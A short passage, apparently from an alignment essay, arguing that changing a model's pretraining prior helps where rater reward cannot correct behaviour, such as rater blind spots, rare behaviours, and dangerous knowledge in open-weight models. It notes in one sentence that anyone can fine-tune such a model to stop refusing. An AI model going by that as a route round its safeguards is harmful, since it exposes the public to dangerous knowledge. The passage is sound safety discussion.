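The case for changing the prior is stronger when the reward can't correct a behaviour. This can happen when raters can't tell a true answer from a false one, or when the behaviour is too rare to appear in training. The case is clearest for dangerous knowledge in a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If raters have overlooked an ordinary stereotype, asking them to look for it is cheaper than pretraining the model again.
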